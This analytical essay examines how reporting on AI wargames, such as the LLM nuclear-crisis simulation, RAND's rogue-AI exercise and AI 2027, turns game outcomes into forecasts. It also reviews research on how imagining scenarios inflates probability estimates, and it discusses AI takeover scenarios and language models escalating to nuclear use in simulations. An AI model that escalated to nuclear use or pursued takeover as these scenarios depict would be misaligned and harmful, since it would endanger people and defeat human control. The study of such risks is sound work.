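Axios' article about Intelligence Rising both reports a game result accurately and turns it into a forecast. The body correctly quotes Gruetzemacher and colleagues as saying that a race dynamic "generally emerges" between companies. But the article opens by saying that the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition "will drive reckless adoption of unsafe technologies". This turns what generally happened in a game into a prediction about the world, and "validates" makes three facilitators'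 recollections sound like a test. The headline offers a view of "the future of AI", although one of the key conclusions listed in the article is that AI can take wildly diverging paths.

With a small change, the opening could have read "In a board game about the AI race, the companies usually neglect safety," which is accurate and still interesting.

### Twenty games out of twenty-one

A study from King's College London attracted much more attention, and its main number changed meaning several times before it reached readers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, with no human players. Each pairing of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. In every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30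 actions without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

The paper reports the figure of 95%, or 20 games out of 21, for two different results. In 95% of games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In 95% of games, at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target. Although the two percentages are equal, Payne also writes that crossing this threshold was "less common" than signalling, which is true if one counts sides instead of games. Each model played 14 sides (12 against rivals and two against itself), and the table gives the share in which it reached each level.

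| | Signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | Strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In total, 32 of the 42 sides (76%) crossed the tactical threshold. GPT-5.2's overall rate was 64%, but it crossed the threshold in only one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one.

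The 95% may include a few games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne gave every action a hidden score and counted anything from 450 upwards as tactical use. But a threat to destroy the enemy's cities scores 850, so it would be counted even if the side making it fired nothing. Payne reports three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games and nobody fired later, the share of games with actual nuclear use would be 17 out of 21, or 81%.

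Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but the models chose it only once. Payne built in accidents that replaced 5% to 15% of nuclear-level choices with an action up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in a scenario whose instructions stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action" and that failing to act first meant certain destruction.

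The rules also help explain why no model conceded, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the side with the more escalatory action gained territory, and territory decided the winner. Several scenarios also included warnings that a player would lose its allies or its standing in the world if it backed down. Under those rules, conceding would usually have been a poor move.

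So the study supports the level 3 claim that these models nearly always reached the nuclear threshold in these scenarios and under this scoring. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding. He also writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

### "95% of the time"

King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the milder meaning in its headline but later quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. Both statements match the paper, but a journalist who read only the headline would have written a less alarming story than one who read the quotation.

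The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* correctly explains that at least one model used a tactical weapon in 20 out of 21 matches. It also says the models "launched strategic strikes three times", which makes two accidental strikes sound deliberate.

The Tom's Guide headline that begins *We're doomed* says that AIs launch nuclear weapons "95% of the time". The 95% is a share of games, but the headline makes it sound like a share of occasions. A game could last up to 40 turns, and one strike by either side was enough to count it in the 95%. The two sides made 658 choices over a total of 329 turns. Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions, including mere announcements, that were followed by another turn. Even if every choice in the last turn of every game was also nuclear, nuclear-level actions would make up 47% of choices, and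 actual launches would make up a smaller share.

Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* understates Payne's results. It reports tactical nuclear use in about 75% of games and strategic threats in about half, while Payne reports 95% and 76%. The lower figures are close to the averages of the three models' rates, 76% and 43%, so the writer may have taken them from a table of models and mistaken them for shares of games. The headline's "almost always" is too strong for the article's own figures but fits Payne's 95% quite well.

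Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) includes the word "simulated" in its headline, but many readers will forget it. The article reports that when an enemy used nuclear weapons, opponents de-escalated 25% of the time. In the paper, the 25% covers all nuclear-level actions, including signalling, and the figure after tactical use or worse is 18%. Payne also made the results sound more like a forecast by telling Axios that the agents are "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" and "do it routinely". He was talking about his simulation, but his words could equally describe AI systems in a real command centre.

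In *Silicon triggers*, which relays a New Scientist report, the Turkish outlet Harici writes that the models appear "significantly more willing than humans" to use nuclear weapons in simulated crises. Payne's games had no human players. He does contrast the models with the human record since 1945, but no real leader has faced his scoring rules. Harici's claim may well be right, but the better evidence for it comes from an earlier study that Payne cites. Max Lamparth and colleagues put both national security experts and language models through a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

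Partiet FOR, a Norwegian political party, cites Payne's paper as the source for an article arguing that only mutual cooperation, not mutual deterrence, leads away from mutual destruction. The article warns about automation and "machines that don't grasp stakes". The paper does report that nuclear threats rarely made opponents back down, which gives critics of deterrence some support. But it can't show that cooperation would have worked better, because in its games one side's gain was always the other's loss and neither could win by cooperating. The models also wrote about the stakes at length. Payne suggests that they may lack fear, which is different from failing to grasp the stakes.

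An older case shows that a story can spread like this without any game behind it. TweakTown ran the headline *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, and the line below it explained that the "killing" took place in a simulation. The story came from a 2023 talk by Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, who later said that he had misspoken and that the scenario was a thought experiment. A thought experiment had been reported as a simulation result, which the headline then presented as a real death.

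### Robot Insurgency in a newsletter

*FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12* (2025), a newsletter, treated RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise more fairly when it summarised it three weeks after publication. The summary opens with "Red Alert", but it then says the wargame "imagines" a cyber onslaught on the United States, so readers can tell the attack is invented. The title of the full article, "Are we ready for a rogue AI attack? We should be", recommends preparing without giving a probability. That is a fair use of the exercise, because the case for a hotline or a shutdown plan doesn't depend on an attack being likely.

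According to the next sentence, which is less careful, national security officials' "entire playbook breaks" when they can't attribute an attack. But most of the players weren't officials, and they identified several steps worth taking regardless of who was responsible, so the playbook didn't break entirely.

On RAND's web page for the report, Smith and colleagues attribute the players' pessimism about fighting a rogue AI to the script, and they describe the report as "an initial view into potential issues and options". A writer who quoted either sentence in full would be unlikely to turn it into a forecast.

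The full report also contains a claim about likelihood that readers could mistake for a result. Smith and colleagues write that the US government is unlikely to be able to deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance, and that policy will more likely develop through crises. They wrote this to explain why RAND runs the exercises, and they cite a working paper by Joel Predd, one of the report's four authors. It would be wrong to write that "RAND's exercises found that Washington will act only after a disaster", because that presents a reason for holding the exercises as their outcome and changes "more likely" to "will".

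Citing a large number of games can also make a finding seem better supported than it is. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page mentions "hundreds of immersive simulations", which describes a training programme well, but the published findings on Robot Insurgency are based on only four runs.

### What the exercises could have told the writers of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's counts need similar care. The project's page says that "more than a dozen" tabletop exercises with hundreds of people informed *AI 2027*, and elsewhere that the team has run "over 30 iterations" of an exercise. These statements don't conflict, because only the first is about what went into the scenario. Writing that "more than 30 war games support AI 2027" would merge them. Replacing "informed" with "support" would also imply that the games had tested the scenario and that it had passed.

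"Informed by" is a modest phrase, and the exercises were only one of several influences. In the foreword to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) credit background research, expert interviews and trend extrapolation, and admit that "much of this is guesswork". The scenario's website also lists wargames. The team wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started over many times until they had a version they found plausible.

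The game could have helped with some of those questions, but not with when the superhuman coder will arrive, because it starts with that coder already built. The early chapters also contain forecasts that anyone can check, such as a score of 65% for the AI agents of mid-2025 on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. The game couldn't have produced that number because it starts in 2027.

After April 2027, the story depends much more on choices. A president has to decide how far to trust a company, the company has to decide whether to slow down when its AI looks untrustworthy, and the Chinese government has to decide what to do about falling behind. Watching players argue over these decisions might well have given the writers ideas or shown them that a plot was too neat. The evidence is still about players, with the weaknesses that brings, but it does concern the kind of decisions the story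 depends on.

The exercises also informed the scenario, and the scenario supplies the starting position for the exercises. If a run then turns out like the scenario, that is weak confirmation, because the same people's assumptions shaped both. Someone who cites the scenario and the game as separate sources is partly counting one source twice.

The number of endings in a scenario doesn't show how likely each one is, though a reader might take two endings for even odds. *AI 2027* has one ending in which the race continues and humanity loses, and another in which the leading company slows down and things go better. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the racing ending first, then wrote the other because they "wanted to also depict a more hopeful way things could end".

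### Marcus's objection

The best-known complaint about how people read the scenario comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he notes that even Vice President JD Vance claims to have read the scenario. Marcus likes the aim of stirring people to act but wishes readers took the story less seriously. He considers it "a conceivable scenario" presented with the graphs and citations of a scientific forecast, and thinks the real future will almost certainly be different.

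Marcus illustrates how improbable the story is by supposing that it needs eight things to happen, each with a 5% chance, which he considers generous. If they are independent, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about four in a hundred billion. This method is right for a story that needs every step, but the result depends almost entirely on the 5%, for which he offers no calculation. At 50% per step the total is 0.4%, and at 80% it is 17%. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, since a company that has automated its coding is much better placed to automate the rest of its research.

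Events could end badly under other scripts too, so the chance that they follow one script is different from the chance that they end badly.

The scenario comes with a separate forecast of when superhuman coding will arrive. Marcus finds it thoughtful, but writes that it shows that superhuman coding "could come in 2027, not, by any stretch, that it will". Only one of the three forecasts it contains gave even a 50% chance by 2027, and all three allowed for a much later date. The main story gives a single date and leaves out this range.

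The AI Futures Project reasonably answers that it calls the scenario a best guess and publishes its probabilities separately. Marcus finds "best guess" very subjective and doubts that it rests on a systematic comparison of alternatives. But a best guess can have a low probability without being a bad guess. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best guess for eight tosses is eight heads. That is the most probable sequence, but its probability is only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. So Marcus can be right that the story as written almost certainly won't happen, and the AI Futures Project can also be right that it knows of no likelier story with as much detail.

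The answer is only a partial excuse, because the scenario's own wording makes it easy to confuse possibility with likelihood. Its first sentence, which begins "We predict", is a forecast of how great the impact of superhuman AI will be. A few lines later, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence "could" arrive by the end of the decade, which is closer to a claim about possibility. A reader has to notice this difference and remember it through a story told in the present tense with a date on every chapter.

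### The forecasts beside the story

The AI Futures Project has tried to correct the record on *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures blogging and AMA* points to a post that collects objections to the scenario and the team's responses. In January 2026, the project published another post, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings", on how its forecasts had changed since the scenario came out.

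The *AI 2027* scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median date for a similar milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. That date had been late 2029, and in April 2026 he moved it to mid-2028. Anyone who cited *AI 2027* as his forecast at the start of 2026 would therefore have been off by more than two years. Forecasters are supposed to revise their dates when the evidence changes, so a published scenario may no longer match its author's forecast.

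The evidence for these forecasts doesn't come from games. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that their model had relied on measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. They weren't sure what task length would amount to full automation, so they added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up software engineers. For the second, they estimate how long the extra speed takes to double. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5. Two doublings would raise it to 2, making engineers three times as fast as they would be without AI.

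On November 10, 2026, the project's forecast timelines became much shorter. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on an estimate by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. These figures imply that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8), five months earlier than in the scenario. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, which would give a multiplier between about 1.2 and 2.4 with the same 80%.

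This counts against Marcus's prediction that the scenario was too early by years, if not decades. It doesn't affect his objection to treating a story as a forecast, and it doesn't validate the exercises, because the pace of progress was never one of their results. It does bear on the step from level 4 to level 5. If AI research is speeding up this much, the game's starting position is more probable than it looked in the spring. METR's estimate doesn't show whether people would lose control from there.

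The update is also easy to misquote. Lifland and colleagues write that an AI able to replace the best human researchers will "likely" arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out the numbers and the assumption about a slowdown. That assumption matters to a government because it has to decide whether to slow down.

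## Why a scenario seems more likely after people have imagined or played it

Picturing an event tends to make it seem more likely, so a reader can overestimate the danger after reading about a crisis game, even if they quote all its numbers correctly. In 1964, Robert Levine at RAND worried that the scenario people had played would become more real to them than the ones they had not explored. Psychologists began testing the idea in the 1970s, though with elections and football instead of crisis games.

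### Picturing a winner

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*). Students who imagined a Carter victory then rated it as more likely than the others did, although neither group had learned anything new about the election from the exercise.

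In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl, one of the big end-of-season games. But the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted.

Carroll also had some students explain the event they had imagined, but this didn't further change how likely they thought it was. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because people build a chain of causes leading to it. Carroll's result suggests that imagining the event is enough. This fits the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. If he is right, a takeover in a crisis game could make a takeover seem more likely even when the facilitator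 never explains how the AI managed it.

If a scenario seems more likely because it is easy to imagine, one that is hard to imagine should seem less likely after people try. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this with an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus (*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, 2012, a reprint of work from 1985). Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, while others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read the description, those who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who struggled to imagine the obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to.

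This reversal matters for people who dismiss AI takeover because they can't picture it, since their difficulty may have more to do with their imagination than with AI. A crisis game makes takeover much easier to picture by supplying a president, a deadline and a person across the table who speaks for the AI. That could make a player's estimate of its likelihood more or less accurate, depending on what the estimate was before the game.

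Sherman and colleagues cite six earlier publications, including Carroll's, in which imagining or explaining an outcome made it seem more likely. In one, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. So the evidence for the effect doesn't come from a single experiment, and the effect can change what people do as well as what they say. But these were short exercises about fairly ordinary events, so the size of the effect after four hours of playing the president is unknown.

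### The invasion of Poland

Games also add detail, which can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. The best-known evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland that year.

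The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. These can't both be right. If A is the invasion and B is the suspension, then

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A|B) ≤ P(B)

because P(A|B), the probability of an invasion given a suspension, is at most 1. Every future that contains both events is also a future that contains the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy, and it is what Gary Marcus had in mind when he multiplied the chances of the steps in *AI 2027*.

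They found the same pattern among 245 students, who gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than a thousand people, and a 3.1% chance to a California earthquake that caused such a flood. These differences are small in percentage points, even for Poland, where the longer story more than tripled the estimate. The experiment can't show whether a story would also triple an estimate that started at 10%, which would matter much more for policy.

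People seem to make this error largely because they see one detail as helping to cause another. In another problem, a health survey had randomly selected a Mr. F. from the men of British Columbia. Of the students who saw it, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was a different man, Mr. G., the error rate fell to 29%, presumably because one man's age doesn't explain another man's heart attack.

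Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how probable an effect is given its cause than how probable it is that both will happen. The answer to the first question then serves as an anchor, a starting point that people don't adjust enough. In an AI crisis game, this would produce the slide from level 4 to level 5. In the earlier example, a takeover had a 60% chance if the premises held, and the chance that the premises held and the takeover happened was 6%. A player who starts from 60% and cuts it to 25% to allow for the premises will feel cautious, but the estimate will still be about four times too high.

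Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did, even though the first version includes killings for that reason and any other. The effect tends to occur when the motive is reasonable but not obvious. The motives that players hear in a debrief, when the person who played the AI reveals what it was after, fit that description rather well.

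Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios lead people to give too much weight to a plan made of likely steps and too little to the many unlikely ways it can fail. A facilitator who rules on one move at a time can easily make this mistake. Suppose an AI's plan has seven steps, each with a 90% chance of success given the ones before. If the facilitator lets each step succeed because it would probably work, the plan succeeds in every run, though its real chance is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Rolling a ten-sided die for each step would avoid this.

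A reasonable objection to the Poland experiment is that no forecaster saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the question about Poland may have reminded people of a cause that the others had overlooked. In that case the lower estimate was the mistake. But Poland was under martial law at the time, so professional analysts had probably not forgotten it. The objection also doesn't apply to Mr. F., because those students saw both statements.

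Another dispute concerns how the question is put. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such errors disappear if people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had already found some evidence of this. When they asked 147 students for percentages in the heart attack problem, 65% gave the higher figure to the narrower group, compared with only 25% of other students who were asked how many men out of a hundred. Counting cases evidently reduces the error a good deal but doesn't eliminate it. In 2001, Kahneman ran joint experiments with Ralph Hertwig, a collaborator of Gigerenzer's, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and the two sides still disagreed about what the results meant.

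### Futures that add up to 158%

Consultants sell scenario exercises as a remedy for overconfidence. The client imagines a full story for each of a wide range of futures, and is supposed to become less sure of the one they expected. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this on political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts worked through ways Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy.

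The economist Bryan Caplan reports (Econlib, 2006) that the experts' probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's total was 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen, so the exercise made them less accurate.

LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, describes the evidence on accuracy as limited, but reports that the inflation was greater for experts than for well-informed outsiders, and greater for scenarios of change than for the status quo. It was also greater for the people Tetlock calls foxes, who are self-critical and draw on many ideas, than for hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory. Foxes were otherwise the better forecasters. AI crisis games often invite open-minded specialists to spend an afternoon imagining drastic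 change, so by Tetlock's results their players should be among the most susceptible.

When Tetlock pointed out the error, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes tended to keep the proportions they had reached during the exercise. Suppose a fox had given an outcome 15% before the exercise and 40% after it, and the fox's probabilities now added up to 158%. Dividing each one by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100% but leave that outcome at about 25%, so much of the inflation may remain.

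One account of why this happens is support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). Its main idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

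s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. Describing an event in more detail, by "unpacking" it into the ways it could happen, tends to increase its support.

In an invented example, a game can end with an AI takeover, a pause in AI development, or advanced AI under human control. Each ending has a support of 3 when somebody describes it. But a player judging the chance of takeover groups the other two endings as "anything else", and this vague phrase has a support of only 4 instead of 6. The player therefore gives takeover a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 4), or 43%. If the player judges each of the other endings the same way, the three probabilities add up to 129%.

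The theory also suggests a remedy, which is for the facilitator to describe the two other endings as fully as the takeover. Their support then goes back up to 6, and the probability of takeover falls to 33%. After twenty minutes on how the AI won, a debrief could spend another twenty on how people might have kept control.

Support theory doesn't fit all the evidence. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, such as takeover and no takeover, their judged probabilities add up to exactly 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%, so judged probabilities don't always come out too high. They proposed an extension of the theory to account for these totals.

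### When a player is right to move

People can also be too sure that something won't happen. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics reason about history. Those with strong theories were more likely to deny that events could easily have turned out differently. Many could still surprise themselves by working through the implications of a particular what-if. But the more effort experts put into such alternatives, the greater the risk that they would assign too much probability to too many of them.

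In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people became less overconfident when they had to write down a reason why their answer might be wrong. Tetlock's exercises also reduced hindsight bias, the tendency to remember one's forecasts as better than they were. When experts reviewed the situation as it had looked at the time, they remembered their forecasts more accurately, though still not perfectly.

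Experts also often change their minds too little. LeCompte reports that when events proved Tetlock's hedgehogs wrong, they shifted their views by only 19% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, while the foxes shifted by 59%. A vivid game might push a stubborn person closer to the right answer, but it would also push someone who was already worried in the same direction, and that person may have had no reason to move.

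Whether a player should change their estimate therefore depends on what they learned. Finding out that a shutdown would take three days is a reason to revise it, and an engineer can check that figure. If the player can say only that the takeover felt very real, the higher estimate is probably a product of imagination.

A little training may keep the benefits of scenarios while avoiding most of the inflation in perceived likelihood. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a project that gave forecasters less than an hour of training a year, either in probability or in developing scenarios. The scenario training covered best and worst cases but also taught forecasters that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. Collins calls the training a rare exception to the general lack of evidence that people can learn to overcome their biases. Organisers of crisis games could easily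 give such a lesson before play starts.

### What players believed before and after

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether AI crisis games raise players' estimates of AI risk. The closest measurement is in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares 89 people's answers before and after a public event at Harvard that did not include a game. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the overall change look larger than it was. The share of people who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%, a net change of about seven people.

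Everyone in this sample attended the event, so there is no comparison group. Some may have been persuaded by a good argument, others may have been swayed by the people around them, and a few may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The audience was also far from typical, since its average estimate was above 50% before anyone spoke. People who start that high have less room to move up than a sceptical official would.

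Questions about priorities should be treated separately from questions about likelihood. The share of the Harvard audience who strongly agreed that AI existential risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but a person can reasonably change their mind about that without changing their estimate of the risk, for example because they have realised how little anyone is doing about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had AI experts rate nine statements, including that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" and that AGI is too far away to worry about, before and after a reading. Such ratings would be a useful addition to a study of games, but agreement on a five-point scale can't show whether someone's probability has gone from 2% to 4% or from 2% to 40%.

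The only evidence about the games themselves comes from impressions and personal reports. *Rehearsing the Future*, an essay that recommends tabletop exercises, credits them with developing "muscle memory that written strategies alone cannot provide". That may be right, but it is an advocate's description of a skill, and the essay doesn't measure players' beliefs. Adler wrote that a crisis simulation had changed how he thinks about AI risk, and that playing a misaligned AI gave him an interesting perspective on trying to succeed as one. This is good evidence that a game can affect a thoughtful player, but he gave no estimate from before the game to compare with a later one, and people whose views didn't change are less likely to write about it. The surveys that CSER collects from players of Intelligence Rising could be more informative once it publishes them, especially if they ask for probabilities.

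### An experiment with the dice

The AI Futures exercise already has most of what a good experiment needs. A dice roll decides whether the AI in the game has bad goals, and the result is not evidence about real AI. The organisers could ask every player, before and after the game, how likely people are to lose control of real AI by 2035. If players whose game had an AI with bad goals ended up with higher estimates than players whose game had an AI with good goals, the dice roll would have caused the difference.

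That difference might be partly reasonable, because a misaligned AI may show its opponents a path to takeover that the other groups never see. To control for this, the organisers could give all players the same written list of the paths and obstacles that came up in any run, then ask for their estimates again. If the difference remained, the vividness of the run would be the most likely explanation.

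If estimates typically vary by 25 percentage points from player to player, the experiment would need about 98 players for each kind of AI to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. Players in the same run influence each other, so with ten players per run and a correlation of 0.1 between their estimates, the number rises to about 186, or 19 runs, for each kind. Using each player's earlier estimate as a baseline could cut this roughly in half. The AI Futures Project has already run its game more than thirty times, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

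Comparing groups with different dice rolls can't show whether playing inflates estimates in general, since both groups play. To test that, the organisers would have to invite more people than they have seats for and choose the players by lot. The others would spend the same afternoon reading and discussing the arguments, without roles or a story. Half of each group could estimate only the probability of losing control, while the other half estimated the probability of every possible outcome, without being reminded that the total should be 100%. A higher total among the players would be the same error that Tetlock found.

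Researchers could also ask everyone again three months later, since an effect that fades within a week matters less for policy than one that lasts until the next budget. Nobody can soon check an estimate for 2035, so the questionnaire should include some events that will be settled within a year, such as whether a government orders an AI company to withdraw a model. Those answers would show whether the game had improved the players' forecasts or only made the players more alarmed.

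## What can be decided without knowing the likelihood

An official who has just played a crisis game can't wait until 2035 to find out whether it improved their judgement of the risk. Some measures can be justified without knowing the probability, but not all, although people often argue that policy doesn't need one because governments prepare for many wars and epidemics they don't expect. We can use simple arithmetic to tell which measures depend on the probability.

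### The threshold for acting

A measure is worth its cost if

p × H > C

where p is the probability of the crisis, H is the harm that the measure would avert if the crisis came, and C is the cost. Dividing both sides by H gives a threshold: p must be greater than C/H. A $10 million plan for isolating infected data centres that would avert $10 billion of harm pays if the crisis has a chance above 0.1%. A $100 billion restriction on AI training that would avert $1 trillion pays only above 10%.

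The official can use this rule without an exact p. In the earlier calculation, one route to losing control contributed from 1.2 to 30 percentage points of risk, depending on how probable the premises were. The plan is worth buying at both ends of that range, so people who disagree about the risk can still agree on the plan. The restriction is well worth its cost at 30% but not at 1.2%, so its supporters have to narrow the range first.

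Even a low threshold requires a judgement of likelihood. If the chance of a crisis is one in a million, which is consistent with saying it "could" happen, the $10 million plan averts only $10,000 of expected harm. No government should pay for defences against an AI that hypnotises the population over the radio, because that is obviously too unlikely. The judgement becomes harder when many proposals compete. A thousand such plans would cost $10 billion, and every sponsor can say that their crisis is possible.

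H also depends on a likelihood, because a measure may not work. If the plan and the restriction each have an even chance of failing, both thresholds double, to 0.2% and 20%. The plan is probably still worthwhile, but the restriction may not be.

Sometimes the best option is to pay for better information about the likelihood before deciding. Suppose p is either 1% or 20%, and the official considers the two equally likely. Imposing the restriction at once has an expected gain of $5 billion (0.105 × $1,000 billion − $100 billion). If the government first learned which figure was right, it would impose the restriction only at 20%, where it gains $100 billion. There is a 50% chance of that, so its expected gain is $50 billion. Finding out is therefore worth up to $45 billion, although it is worth less if the crisis might arrive before the government has the answer.

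### Dangers on both sides

A supporter of the restriction may object that $1 trillion is far too low an estimate of the harm, since an AI takeover could kill everyone. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, the harm is $80 quadrillion and the threshold drops to one in 800,000. Showing that a takeover is possible then seems almost enough to justify the restriction. But an opponent can make the same calculation for a disaster that the restriction might cause, such as a reckless government building the most powerful AI while careful ones hold back.

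RAND has run games about both dangers. Eight days before its Robot Insurgency report, it published *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report on six runs of a game about falling behind China. Players first hear that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

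According to Predd and colleagues, players who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or slow China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. All the players had heard the same briefing, in which both dangers were possible, so they disagreed because they weighed the dangers differently. An official who read only one of the two RAND reports might form very different priorities from a colleague who read only the other.

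When a policy reduces one risk but increases another, we need to estimate how much each risk changes to decide whether to adopt it. Suppose an American pause in AI development would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 8% to 4% but raise the chance of domination by a hostile government from 5% to 10%. If the two disasters are equally bad and can't both happen, the pause raises the total risk from 13% to 14%. If it cut the chance of losing control to 2% instead, the total would fall to 12%. Both disasters are possible in either case, and treating them as even worse wouldn't change whether the pause is the better choice, as long as they remain equally bad.

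Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, try to avoid this choice. They want the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, rather than concentrate on winning the race or restrict progress. This is attractive where one measure reduces several dangers, but the budget is still limited, and dividing it between disasters requires some idea of which are more likely.

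### What "no regrets" leaves out

Smith and colleagues chose Robot Insurgency because of the potential size of the harm, and because preparing for it might also help against a state or criminals using AI for a cyberattack. The preparations overlap because a rogue AI would also act through computer networks, at least at first.

Knowing how much harm a crisis would do, even without knowing how likely it is, is enough to justify a two-hour exercise. If a session costs $50,000 and has a 1% chance of leading to a plan that would avert $10 billion of harm in a crisis, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the chance of the crisis is above 0.05%. The size of the harm alone would be a poor argument for halting AI development, and Smith and colleagues don't use it for that.

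Their second reason is better, because it lowers the likelihood needed to justify any measure that is useful against more than one attacker. The players' "no-regret" responses, which ranged from isolating data centres to planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles, were also useful against more than one attacker.

But the players were choosing after an attack had already happened. Their options were worth taking whoever was responsible, but not necessarily if there had been no attack. Isolating a data centre in a year without such an attack would cut off its customers for no benefit. Better passwords and backups at a waterworks would help even in that year, because ordinary criminals attack waterworks too.

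The rule can include this difference. If B is the benefit that a measure brings without any AI crisis, the threshold becomes

p > (C − B)/H

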